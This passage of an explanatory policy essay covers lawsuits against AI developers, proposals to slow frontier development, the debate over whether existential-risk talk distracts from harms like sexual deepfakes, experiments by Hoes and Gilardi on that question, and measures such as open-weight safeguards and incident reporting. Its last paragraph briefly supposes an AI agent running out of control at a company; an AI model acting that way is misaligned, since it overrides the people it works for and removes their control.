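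In the United States, California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face break-in, alleging that inadequate safeguards made the break-in foreseeable, according to the *Los Angeles Times*. Four days earlier, Public Citizen and other non-profits had sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division. *Claims Journal* reported that the non-profits want a court to block further development of the most advanced models. Both suits are only weeks old, so they indicate the plaintiffs' fears but don't establish what the law requires.

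Proposals to slow development go further than the existing rules, but none is binding yet. In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the American government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. In November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a law requiring risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies. It would let the government block risky training and make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. According to Axios, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a leading company would shape the rules to suit itself.

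Deepfakes and general-purpose AI pose different practical problems for regulators. Regulators know what a nudification site does wrong, but they may not be able to find its owner or collect a fine. General-purpose AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic are easy to find, but regulators have to decide how safe a model must be, and the companies hold much of the evidence.

### The dispute over attention

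Some critics think talk of catastrophe draws effort away from people whom AI is already harming. In 2023 an editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI already posed risks. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) summarises a related argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential plans for governing AI can make documented social, political and environmental harms less visible.

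*Big bang, low bar* disagrees with the editorial, arguing that the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it must be before people can safely ignore it. That is a good reason to study catastrophic risks, but it doesn't determine how much of a limited budget they should get.

Much of this dispute doesn't correspond to the choice between deepfakes and general-purpose models. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that Britain's House of Lords also warned that exaggerated fears about human extinction must not distract policymakers. The Lords' list of near-term dangers included both cyberattacks and child sexual exploitation material, so someone could fully accept the argument against "doomsday" talk and still rank hacking above image abuse.

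The opposite worry is that visible harms draw attention away from worse ones. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. They argue that talk of extinction hasn't produced lasting public pressure, and that concern rises when people hear about closer problems such as lost jobs, damaged relationships and mental illness. This could lead politicians to favour visible harms, since a minister can introduce voters to women who may be helped by a ban on nudification apps, but can't show them the victims of a cyberattack that was prevented.

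The EU regulation that banned nudification tools is weak evidence that concern about fake nudes displaced work on hacking or weapons. The regulation also postponed duties for high-risk AI systems by up to 16 months, according to ComplexDiscovery's *EU rewrites the AI Act's clock and bans nudification tools* (2026), but those duties mostly concern uses such as hiring and credit decisions. The EU's powers over general-purpose models began on time in August.

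Other writers think the two camps have more in common than they admit. In *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency* (2025), the security researcher Carlini describes AI dangers as points on one spectrum, which differ mainly in how capable the models would have to be. Personalised scams need little more than the models of early 2025, mass unemployment needs much better ones, and human extinction needs better ones still. Carlini would like the people who worry about different points to stop fighting each other and persuade everyone else that there is something to worry about.

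*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues more specifically that the harm AI already does can make other threats to humanity more likely or harder to handle. For instance, people who have learned to dismiss real videos as deepfakes might ignore a real emergency broadcast. If so, work on deepfakes would also reduce the worst-case risk, though the paper doesn't estimate by how much. Allies who accept both arguments still have to divide a limited budget.

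### Experiments on crowding out

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether reading about one kind of danger makes people care less about the other. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants in total: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

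The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductions. One group's headlines were about existential threats from AI, another's about its immediate harms, and the third's about its benefits. A control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten the headlines from real ones in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in style wouldn't affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how significant they would be if they happened.

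As intended, the headlines about existential threats raised ratings of AI's ability to cause such threats, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and 0.25 in June. If they also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen.

| Rating of immediate harms | Change in the earlier experiment | Change in June |
|---|---|---|
| AI's ability to cause them, 1 to 5 | +0.18 (February) | +0.12 |
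| Likelihood within ten years, 1 to 10 | +0.36 (May) | +0.07 |
| Impact if they happened, 1 to 10 | −0.42 (May) | +0.11 |

Only the rise of 0.18 was clearly significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests. The fall of 0.42 narrowly missed the usual 0.05 threshold, with an adjusted p-value of 0.051. That fall is the only result that fits the distraction hypothesis, and it didn't appear again in the larger June experiment. A rough calculation from the June p-value gives a plausible range from a fall of 0.2 points to a rise of 0.4, so a large loss of concern is unlikely.

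In all groups, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. Hoes and Gilardi report no consistent evidence of distraction. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes further and says the distraction claim "simply is not true", which is too strong given the mixed results and the narrow question the experiments could answer.

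Participants in the experiments could give every danger a high rating, because worrying about one didn't use up anything they needed for another. But a parliament has a limited number of days for debate, and a research council can't give the same money to two teams. A ministry could move its best staff from one danger to the other even while the public worries about both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* likewise says that the experiments don't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

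The experiments also measured reactions to five headlines rather than to years of news coverage. The main public concerns in the results were ethical problems, bias, misinformation and lost jobs, so the experiments reveal little about sexual deepfakes. The published test concerns only whether talk of existential risk reduces concern about immediate harms, so it doesn't address the fear that visible harms draw attention away from worse ones. A better test for policy would track grants, staff and parliamentary time before and after a sudden rise in attention to one risk, such as the outcry over Grok or the reaction to the Hugging Face break-in.

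### Work that reduces both risks

Some measures would help with both risks, which makes their ranking less important. Safeguards on open-weight models are the clearest example, because people use these models both to make fake nudes and to hack. The Singapore Consensus, by Bengio and colleagues, calls for developers to assess before release how much harm a model could do if someone deliberately retrained it. It also calls for training data filters, better ways to remove dangerous abilities permanently, and tools for tracing harmful models back to their origin.

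Filtering training data protects better against image abuse, and perhaps biological weapons, than against hacking. A developer can remove abusive pictures without making the model less useful to honest customers, but removing everything about software flaws would also make it worse at fixing them. Bengio and colleagues accept that prevention will sometimes fail and want more research on how society can withstand misuse.

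Shultz and colleagues propose legal duties for the businesses that nudification sites depend on, including app stores, payment companies, web hosts and domain name registrars. Many fraudsters and sellers of hacking tools use similar services, so a host that checked its customers properly could disrupt all of them. The duties would have less effect on someone who runs a downloaded model at home and sells nothing.

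Better incident reporting would also help. Qiao and colleagues and the Singapore Consensus both recommend sharing reports, and one system could handle both a deepfake case at a school and an AI agent running out of control at a company. If the reporting form recorded separately whether AI had made a picture, written a message or taken an action on a computer, officials could count a case that involved all three without assigning it to a single risk.
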